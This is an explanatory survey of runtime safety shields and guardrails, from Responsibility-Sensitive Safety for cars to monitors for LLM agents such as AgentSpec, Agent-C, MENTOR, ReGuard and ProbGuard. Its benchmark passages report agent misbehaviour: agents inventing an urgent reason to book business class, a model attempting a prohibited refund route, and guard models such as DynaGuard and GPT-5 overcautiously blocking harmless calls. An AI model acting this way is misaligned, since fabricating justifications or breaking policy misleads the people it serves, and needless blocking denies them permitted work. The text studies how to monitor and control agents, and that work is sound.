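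The specification can change too, for instance when a robot discovers an obstacle. Corsi and colleagues compute a separate shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as the robot moves. Keeping only the actions that all of them allow can leave the robot with none, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore also has to discard states with no permitted action, and then any states that lead to them. In their navigation tests, combining shields took up to a few seconds per step and was up to five times faster than computing a new one.

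### What the designer has to supply

For a classical shield, the designer must supply a specification in formal logic, a finite set of observations that the shield can read reliably, and an abstraction that covers everything the environment might do. The system must also start in the winning region. Probabilistic shields also need transition probabilities. Researchers are trying to reduce this work, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model instead of requiring one in advance. Heck and colleagues point out that a learned model can support a provable guarantee only if its error can be bounded.

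The size of the game is the number of states in the specification automaton multiplied by the number in the abstraction. A rule that a condition must always hold needs only one automaton state besides the error state, so most of the growth usually comes from the abstraction. Corsi and colleagues divide each continuous variable into intervals. With *k* intervals for each of *n* variables, the grid has *k*ⁿ cells. Two tanks with 100 levels each have 10,000 combinations, and five have ten billion. Coarser cells reduce the number, but the shield must treat a whole cell as dangerous if any part of it is, so it blocks more actions.

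According to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields scale because designers model only the part of the environment that matters for safety. The water tank's abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use because it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. The abstraction must include the outflow, which the shield needs to detect when the tank might run dry.

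## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its rules for driving

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield protected the water tank against every outflow that its abstraction allowed, but no controller can protect a car against everything that other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy highway, which cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. The car could only rule out such situations by never leaving the car park. The three Mobileye researchers therefore gave up on absolute safety, under which no accident could ever follow from the car's actions. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has the weaker aim that the car should never cause a collision and should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

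Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their definition of "cause" on the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others, and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. RSS turns one interpretation of the duty into formulas. They wanted an interpretation that agrees with how people understand the duty, lets the car drive at a normal pace, and is simple enough for engineers to prove that a car complies. They rejected, for example, a rule that a car may never make another driver slow down, because a car obeying it would block traffic while waiting for a gap.

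"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that road testing cannot replace a proof. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation has a similar weakness, since a new version of the software might confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not reproduce.

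### Five rules and a safe distance

RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in front of others recklessly.
3. Never take the right of way, but wait to be given it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

To make the rule about hitting cars from behind precise, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider two cars in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs some time to respond and may still be accelerating during that time. It then brakes to a stop. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

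d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the highest acceleration the rear car may use during that time,
- b_min is the least braking the rear car must apply afterwards, and
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

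Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 21 metres during its response time and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, which makes 81.5 metres in all. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the safe distance is 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

A situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make its proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and then must brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The front car may do anything except brake harder than b_max.

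Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS safety rule as a condition paired with a control strategy. The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, and the strategy avoids a collision if it starts while the condition is true. Simplex links its recoverable set to its backup controller in the same way. In RSS, the safe distance is the safety predicate, the proper response is the backup, and the consequence model is the equations of motion plus limits on how other drivers behave.

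### Why a proper response is enough

The proof is again an induction, this time over stretches of driving. Assume for now that no car reverses. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, so the first stretch begins safely. After that, there are two possibilities:

- The gap stays safe for ever. Then the cars never collide, because the gap would have to become dangerous before it could shrink to nothing.
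- The gap becomes dangerous at some moment. The rear car then starts its proper response, and the formula guarantees that there is just enough room for it, even if the front car brakes at b_max.

The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and a stopped car waits for a safe gap before moving. Either way, the next stretch begins with a safe gap, so the same argument applies. A car that always responds properly therefore never hits another from behind, provided the front car keeps to the assumptions. If every driver followed the rules, there would be no collisions, a result Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia.

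### Other lanes, junctions and pedestrians

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was following the other, the rear car brakes, and if they were side by side, both stop moving towards each other.

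When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the figures above, that is 163 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would require harder braking from the car going the wrong way.

At a junction, a green light gives a car priority, but it must still brake for another car stuck in its path if it has room to stop. RSS has a similar rule for pedestrians. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may assume that they will stay on the pavement and can pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If they step out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

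If another driver fails to respond properly, for instance by continuing to drift into the car's lane, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre. The manoeuvre, such as braking or moving aside, must avoid the collision if the other driver carries on as before. The car may use only manoeuvres consistent with its proper response to everyone else.

In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each of the other vehicles and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Engineers would then have to analyse all the vehicles together, which would take much more computation and a different kind of proof.

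### Checking the proof by machine

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the rules for motion along the road with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, both cars may use any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and must make the proper response when it is not. Strauss and Mitsch proved that cars following these rules never collide, whichever permitted accelerations they use and however long they drive.

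The proof depends on finding an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For cars at positions x_r and x_f, it is

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max)

The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked at b_min, and the right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked at b_max. As long as the inequality is true, the rear car can stop behind the front car.

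Strauss and Mitsch also proved that no shorter distance is safe, because if the cars start any closer together, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. They proved both results for oncoming cars too. They then derived a monitor from the model and tried it in simulation on a faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when a proper response would still have prevented the crash.

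They left sideways motion for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but its sideways velocity can change direction without a pause, so the same proof does not apply directly. Their equations also leave out tyre friction.

Both the original proof and the machine-checked one assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, an assumption Hasuo calls crucial. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the case where the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision in which the rear car would stop behind the front car's final position but hits the front car before getting there.

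Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and can brake only at 3. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 28.3 metres. But the cars need 35.0 metres, because they come closest three seconds after the rear car starts braking, while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases and use whichever distance is longer.

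### Gaps in the wording of the rules

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) analyzed the wording of the rules rather than the equations, using deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. They found the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents too vague to formalize. This criticism applies more to the wording than to the model, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define exactly which evasive manoeuvres a car has to make.

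The right-of-way rule forbids drivers to take the right of way but doesn't oblige anyone to give it, so four cars at a crossroads could all obey the rule and wait forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty for the drivers, as a group, to let one of them go.

Even the prohibition is hard to formalize. In the first attempt, a car had a duty not to proceed unless everyone else had given way. If the car slid into the junction on a wet road, this became, under the logic, a duty to make everyone else give way, which it cannot do. The revised rule is a duty to stay put unless the car has been granted the right of way.

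Their most serious objection is that RSS checks a car against each neighbour separately, so a car that considers only collisions involving itself may help cause one between two others. For example, it might brake repeatedly until the car behind has to brake hard and is hit by a third car. In their logic, deliberately not refraining from something counts as doing it. They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

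The formal result is narrower than this example. It applies only when the car's action guarantees the accident, and one driver's braking seldom guarantees a crash further back, because the crash would not happen if all the drivers behind responded properly. But a car can satisfy every RSS limit and still make somebody else's mistake more likely to end in a collision. This weakness would be hard to remove, because the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relies on considering cars in pairs.

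### Safety against traffic flow

The guarantee depends on the values engineers put into the formula, and cautious values produce long gaps between cars. The table shows the safe distance for two cars at 20 metres per second when one value at a time differs from the example. The 0.3-second response time comes from example values that Hasuo cites.

| Values | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
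| As in the example | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Response time 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m | 1.7 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m | 3.1 s |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

The two-second rule gives 40 metres at this speed. In the last row, the rear car has to treat the moving car ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally that way. With a lower braking limit, the proof fails whenever the front car brakes harder than the limit, and the rear car cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (about 9.8 metres per second squared), but new tyres or better brakes may take some beyond it.

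Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should choose the values, because these determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The values can differ between automated and human-driven cars, and between dry and icy roads. This makes the compromise public, but someone still has to decide how often the assumptions may be wrong.

### Friction, slopes and ice

How hard a car can brake also depends on the friction between tyres and road and on the force that presses the car onto the surface, which is smaller on a slope. Downhill, gravity also works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. Conditions can differ between two cars on the same stretch. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind it, slightly to one side, is on ice.

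To show how much this matters, they computed safe distances for two cars at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. The shortest was 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent braking behind one with very poor braking. The longest was 727.2 metres, for a rear car on ice behind one with no limit on its braking. A car that always kept the longest distance would be useless on a dry summer road.

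One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a vehicle may operate into many small regions, each with its own limits on braking. In a region where the front car brakes at 0.7 to 1 g and the rear car at 0.6 to 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. The vehicle estimates which region it is in and can use indirect evidence. For example, it might expect ice on a bridge when the air is close to freezing, or a child when a ball rolls into the street. Some regions cover conditions the vehicle was not designed for, where it would usually stop.

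Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded this work, and Weast was an Intel employee. Under the proposal, the proof still holds within each region, but the uncertainty now lies in choosing the region. If the vehicle picks the wrong one, or the road turns to ice while it is braking, the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct, so it does not cover perception errors.

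### Relying on other drivers

Hasuo compares the rules to a contract. The proof for each car assumes that the others behave responsibly, and each car must behave responsibly so the others can rely on it. Human drivers often break such a contract, and Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents.

He argues that the rules are still useful after a crash, because investigators can identify the driver who broke them. Manufacturers would also know in advance when their cars are liable, and he regards the current uncertainty about this as a major obstacle to deployment. The rules assign blame, but a passenger in a blameless car can still be hurt. The requirement to take evasive action offers some protection, though only when a suitable manoeuvre exists. The proofs give no estimate of how many crashes would remain, because that depends on how often people break the assumptions.

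### IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of driving scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when they build a safety model for automated driving. Hasuo notes that advocates of RSS proposed it while the standard was being developed. The standard is technology-neutral, so developers can use RSS or another model.

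IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and warns that compliance does not guarantee the whole system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321, advises developers on how to choose values for the assumptions and check them.

An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that formal publication would follow in the summer. The working group's eight voting members at that time included Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

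## The view that explicit rules can guard tool calls

RSS makes a duty of care precise enough for software to check, but a car must still measure every distance with its sensors. People who favour explicit rules for agents argue that tool calls are easier to check than traffic. Each call arrives structured, and the application can keep an exact record of earlier calls and their results. A short program can therefore check whether the agent looked up an order before refunding it, or whether a refund exceeds the price, without trusting the model that proposed the call. Such rules work the same way for any agent, and an auditor can read them.

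Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compare such rules to contracts in programming, the formal conditions that a piece of code must meet. They object that guardrails built on a second language model can't guarantee anything. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, argue that users should be able to write their own rules because organisations tolerate different risks. A hospital may want a person to approve every change of dose, while a research lab may let an agent adjust doses itself.

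### A refund rule in AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and an action to enforce if they are all true. In one example, a rule pauses a bank transfer to anyone outside the user's family until the user approves it. A rule of the same form for the shop's agent might be:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger
    IssueRefund
check
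    refund_exceeds_order_price
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger fires just before the refund call runs. The condition is a Python function that the shop's developers have to write. It receives the user's request and the history so far, so it can look up the price in the order record the agent fetched earlier. If the lamp cost 40 euros, a refund of 40 euros goes through and a refund of 400 waits for a member of staff. The shop would need a second rule to catch refunds sent to a different card, because a rule applies only when all its conditions are true.

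A rule can consult a person, stop the agent, run a preset action, or have a language model review the plan and propose another step. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a code agent's run.

### AgentSpec's tests on driving, code and robots

Before AgentSpec, Poskitt and Sun helped develop three tools for autonomous driving. LawBreaker expresses traffic laws formally and searches for situations where a driving system breaks them, FixDrive repairs driving behaviour automatically, and μDrive gives users control over how a vehicle drives. AgentSpec reuses μDrive's conditions and actions and FixDrive's rules. Wang and colleagues tested these rules on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in eight scenarios where the vehicle had broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. Apollo passed every run with the rules in place.

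Apollo isn't a language-model agent, and the rules differ from an RSS envelope. When the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away, one rule sets the planner's following distance to 10 metres and its overtaking distance to 20 metres. The 10-metre threshold is the same at every speed, whereas the RSS example required 56.5 metres at 20 metres per second. The rule therefore relies on Apollo's own planner to stop in time.

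The code agent received 750 risky instructions, such as posting a sensitive file online, and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two of the 25 risk categories, the rules flagged none of the agent's 58 programs, but none of those programs contained the flaw the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the other 364 programs. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless.

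In the third test, the agent controlled a robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with them it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. A single rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as allowed to get wet, prevented 96 hazardous tasks.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that the language can express suitable rules, but not that developers would think of them beforehand. In a harder test, they had OpenAI's o1, which they describe as the best model available at the time, write the rules. Given a tenth of the cases, o1 wrote rules that stopped 87% of the remaining risky programs. For driving, it was given no examples, and its rules worked in five of the eight scenarios.

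Some of o1's rules were too broad and others too narrow. One banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a plant, while another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. In the driving test, o1's collision rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

### Agent-C and the order of calls

An AgentSpec rule can depend on earlier calls only if a developer writes code to search the history. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, has a rule language with built-in ways to require one call to come before or after another. Its rules can also set conditions on arguments, earlier results and current records. In the shop, one rule could require the agent to identify the customer by email before opening an order, and require the order to belong to that customer. Another could require refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

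Agent-C checks each call as follows:

1. The model generates a call, and Agent-C looks up the records that the rules mention, such as how the customer paid.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the session's history and translates the history and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make formulas true, determines whether some continuation of the session could still satisfy the rules.
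4. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model generates another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard part of a call and regenerate from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C must request the whole call again. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a session complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. But Agent-C's solver checks only that at least one continuation would satisfy the rules, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' shield requires a safe continuation no matter what the environment does. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could close it later, but can't make the agent close it. If the agent finishes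 with the file still open, the session ends in an error, and a monitor that can only block calls can't do more than this.

Agent-C was tested in December 2025 on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The test used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks added for each domain. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

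| Model and domain | Followed policy without Agent-C | Completed without | Completed with | Harm in adversarial tasks without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% |
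| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in all tasks and caused no harm. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 tried in one adversarial task to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, which its instructions prohibited.

Perfect compliance follows from the theorem if the rules translate the policy correctly, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose a lot for Qwen3-32B but only slightly for the two commercial models, which newer models have since replaced. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed 38.7% of the airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C, but it followed the policy in only 79.3% of them.

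### MENTOR and the company manual

AgentSpec and Agent-C need someone to write rules in a formal language. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a shield from a company's staff manual. Its running example is a travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

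Claude Opus 5 translates the manual once, in advance. Rules about order become formulas in linear temporal logic, the logic used for the water tank's shield, and rules about arguments become constraints for a solver. One instance of the model writes the translation, another writes sample sessions and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. Agreement on the samples is evidence that the translation is right, but it doesn't prove it.

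A program then turns the temporal formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, as in a classical shield. At each point, it marks the tools that would make a violation unavoidable and the tools that would help complete the task. The agent may not finish while a duty, such as making the booking, is unmet. To prevent endless sessions, MENTOR lifts this restriction after a set number of calls.

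These checks need structured data, but requests and tool results are often plain text. A second language model, the labeller, therefore converts them into fixed labels, and all later decisions are deterministic. For example, the labeller might record a distance as "500 km or more" and note that the traveller gave no urgent reason.

Suppose the agent then tries to book business class. MENTOR blocks the call and returns the relevant sentence of the manual with a corrected call for an economy seat. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason for the booking. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 of the runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, a guard model called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly classified even flight searches as needing the user's confirmation.

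Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on MANTRA, a benchmark with four domains. Two come from a later version of τ-bench. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, the agent treats patients. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which all five runs succeeded.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
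| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On AgentOrca, another benchmark, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B improved from 37% to 80% on banking tasks and from 23% to 92% on healthcare tasks. All the agents in these tests were small or mid-sized models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

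MENTOR did better than AgentSpec in most comparisons, but with Qwen3.6, AgentSpec succeeded in 84% of single runs in Operations and MENTOR in 79%. Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules with their own translation process. They left out Agent-C, saying that its code had not been released, although Kamath and colleagues' paper links to the code.

They also found that a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignores the arguments of tool calls when it scores a session. When Qwen3 did the benchmark's patient-registration tasks without a shield, 68% of the runs counted as successes contained a registration that didn't match the agent's own lookup results. None did when Qwen3 received MENTOR's text advice.

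### How the three systems meet the requirements

| System | Safety predicate | Backup controller | Consequence model | Role of language models in the trusted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Met by functions that developers write | Assumes that stopping or a preset action is safe | Assumes that the rule's author foresaw the effects | Optional: writing rules, reviewing plans |
| Agent-C | Met for arguments, order and records | Assumes that making no call is safe | Covers which calls can follow, but not their effects | Recording the customer's consent; optionally writing rules |
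| MENTOR | Met if the labels are correct | Partly met by suggesting a compliant call | Covers only the outcomes in its formal rules | Translating the manual, labelling text |

The case for explicit rules is strongest for the safety predicate. None of the three systems could predict what a migration would do to the shop's live database unless somebody had already written a rule about it. Agent-C also depends on nothing else changing the records while it checks a call.

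MENTOR comes closest to having a backup, but when it gives advice as text, the agent still has to make the suggested call itself. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient's low magnesium by providing a suitable food. MENTOR blocked the model from handing over milk before checking the inventory and advised it to check first. The model repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. It succeeded when MENTOR instead changed the probabilities of the model's next words directly, which is possible only with open-weight models.

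A language model's mistake can still get past an exact check. Some of Agent-C's rules require the customer's confirmation, which the agent records by calling a special tool. If the agent misunderstood the customer, it could record a confirmation the customer never gave, and the solver would accept it.

MENTOR depends on language models more heavily. With Qwen3 as the agent in Sneaky Sasquatch, all three runs succeeded in 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeller, but in 2% to 7% when the labeller was one of five open-weight models with no special training. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68%. In retail, the choice of labeller made little difference. Results also depend on which model translates the manual. In Operations, the same agent succeeded in all three runs in 64% of tasks with Opus 5's translation and in 34% with Claude Sonnet's.

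Anand and colleagues also say that MENTOR is not suitable for agents that must talk with people, because it checks only tool calls. The shop's agent could follow every refund rule in its tool calls and still promise a customer money in its reply.

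## The view that the monitor and its backup must be learned

People who favour learned monitors think that explicit rules miss too many harmful calls, because a tool call's text often doesn't show what the call will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a coding agent whose user asks it to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, which is the build folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. A rule that checks only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

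Pandya and colleagues add that harm often develops over several steps, so a monitor has to evaluate an action by its eventual consequences. They keep the structure of the safety filter but train its monitor and fallback policy on the outcomes of actions. They call the result ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail".

### How ReGuard learns what it can recover from

The designer first defines a failure margin ℓ(*s*), which measures how far a state *s* is from failure and becomes negative once the system has failed. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The margin describes the state of the world, so the designer doesn't have to list dangerous phrases or commands.

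Pandya and colleagues then define a safety value function:

V(*z*) = max over policies of ( min over all future times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ) )

Here *z* is the model's internal representation of the text it has received so far. The minimum is the closest the system comes to failure, and the maximum assumes that the agent does everything it can to avoid failure. If V(*z*) is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. The states where V(*z*) is zero or more play the same role as the winning region of a shield.

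A related function, Q(*z*, *a*), gives the value after the agent takes action *a* and then does its best to stay safe. ReGuard gets both its monitor and its backup from this function. The monitor allows *a* if Q(*z*, *a*) is positive. Otherwise, the backup takes the action with the highest Q.

Nobody can calculate Q exactly for an agent that reads and writes text. Pandya and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. After each simulated step, training moves the estimate towards

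(1 − γ)·ℓ(*s′*) + γ·min{ ℓ(*s′*), max over *a′* of Q(*z′*, *a′*) }

where *s′* and *z′* belong to the next step and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes the training converge. When γ is close to 1, an action is worth roughly the smaller of two numbers: the margin just after it and the best value still available from there. Suppose that steering left leaves a car 9 metres clear of everything, but every later choice ends in a crash. The left turn then gets a negative value, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

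The water tank's shield also found dangerous states by working backwards, but it used a complete model of the tank, and its result was provable. Once trained, ReGuard doesn't need such a model, but its values are only estimates.

### ReGuard on the road and in the shop

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed through a field of obstacles. The model receives a written description of the distance and angle to each obstacle and can only steer. Pandya and colleagues first let each backup steer the whole way.

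| Backup policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the filter that reads exact positions from the simulator. The comparison with GPT-5 favours ReGuard because ReGuard had trained on this task, while GPT-5 had only a prompt and little time to reason. GPT-5 was far too cautious as a monitor. It rejected 94% of the actions from which a good backup could have recovered, while ReGuard rejected 1%.

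ReGuard's monitor errs in the other direction, overestimating how well its backup can recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which the backup would fail (a true-negative rate of 0.56) and let the rest through. In a simplex design, one such error invalidates the safety proof.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three Llama agents of different sizes. ReGuard took over only when its monitor predicted a failure. The same trained copy worked for all three agents and gave each a higher success rate than any other guardrail did. Its main competitor was a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, and trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, which is not an option for a moving car. The agents reached the goal no more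 often with this monitor than without it.

Adding a separately trained backup to this monitor hardly helped. One of the backups reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it controlled the car the whole way, but the monitor switched to it only when the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was usually too late to avoid one. A monitor therefore has to account for what its backup can do. This result is good evidence that the two parts should be matched, but weaker evidence that both must be learned, since simplex designers match them by deriving the switching rule from the backup.

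The shopping test is less convincing. The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. In one case, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unprotected Llama agent removed several cheap items and went to checkout with $118.98 still in the cart, while ReGuard left two items worth $40.94. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, and ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. A short program could also solve this task by removing the most expensive items first, so the result doesn't show that learning is necessary.

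In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to write more forcefully for this driver, but the researchers gave it the correct steering command in its prompt, so the test measures persuasion more than judgement. An agent can also ignore advice it receives after a veto, as Llama 3.1 did when MENTOR told it to check the inventory.

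ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent. To train it for refunds, the shop's developers would have to simulate customers, payments and fraud. They would also need a margin, and it is much harder to measure how far an email is from disclosing too much than how far a cart is from its budget. Each trained guardrail enforces one fixed specification, so the developers might have to retrain it whenever the refund policy changed.

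### ProbGuard's model of an agent's habits

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2026) learns only how the agent's situation tends to develop, and experts define what is unsafe. Wang and Wei developed it with Poskitt and Sun, who had also worked on AgentSpec. They object that AgentSpec's rules react only when a violation is imminent or has already happened.

Their example is a household robot that is cooking dinner when its user asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. Leaving the kitchen is harmless at first, but the risk of a fire grows the longer the stove stays on. An expert picks the conditions that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard then works as follows:

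1. It records many runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state.
2. It turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. In the stove example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives a probability of 16.85%.
3. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state.
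4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

In the household version, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible, so those that never occurred in the recordings still have a small probability.

The chain has no separate probabilities for each action, unlike the Markov decision processes behind probabilistic shields. It describes what the recorded agent usually does. If the developer switches to a new model, or a prompt injection redirects the agent, the old counts may no longer apply.

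ProbGuard's guarantee concerns the accuracy of its estimates. If *p* is the true probability of staying safe and *p̂* is the estimate, then

Pr(|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The agent may still be dangerous, since ProbGuard could accurately estimate a 40% chance of an accident. The guarantee requires that the next state depend only on the current one, which fails if the expert leaves out a condition that matters.

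It also takes a lot of data. Wang and Wei calculate that household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, and that driving needs 185 to 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. They used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments, which test only whether the warnings are useful in practice.

The household agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, produced these results:

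| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
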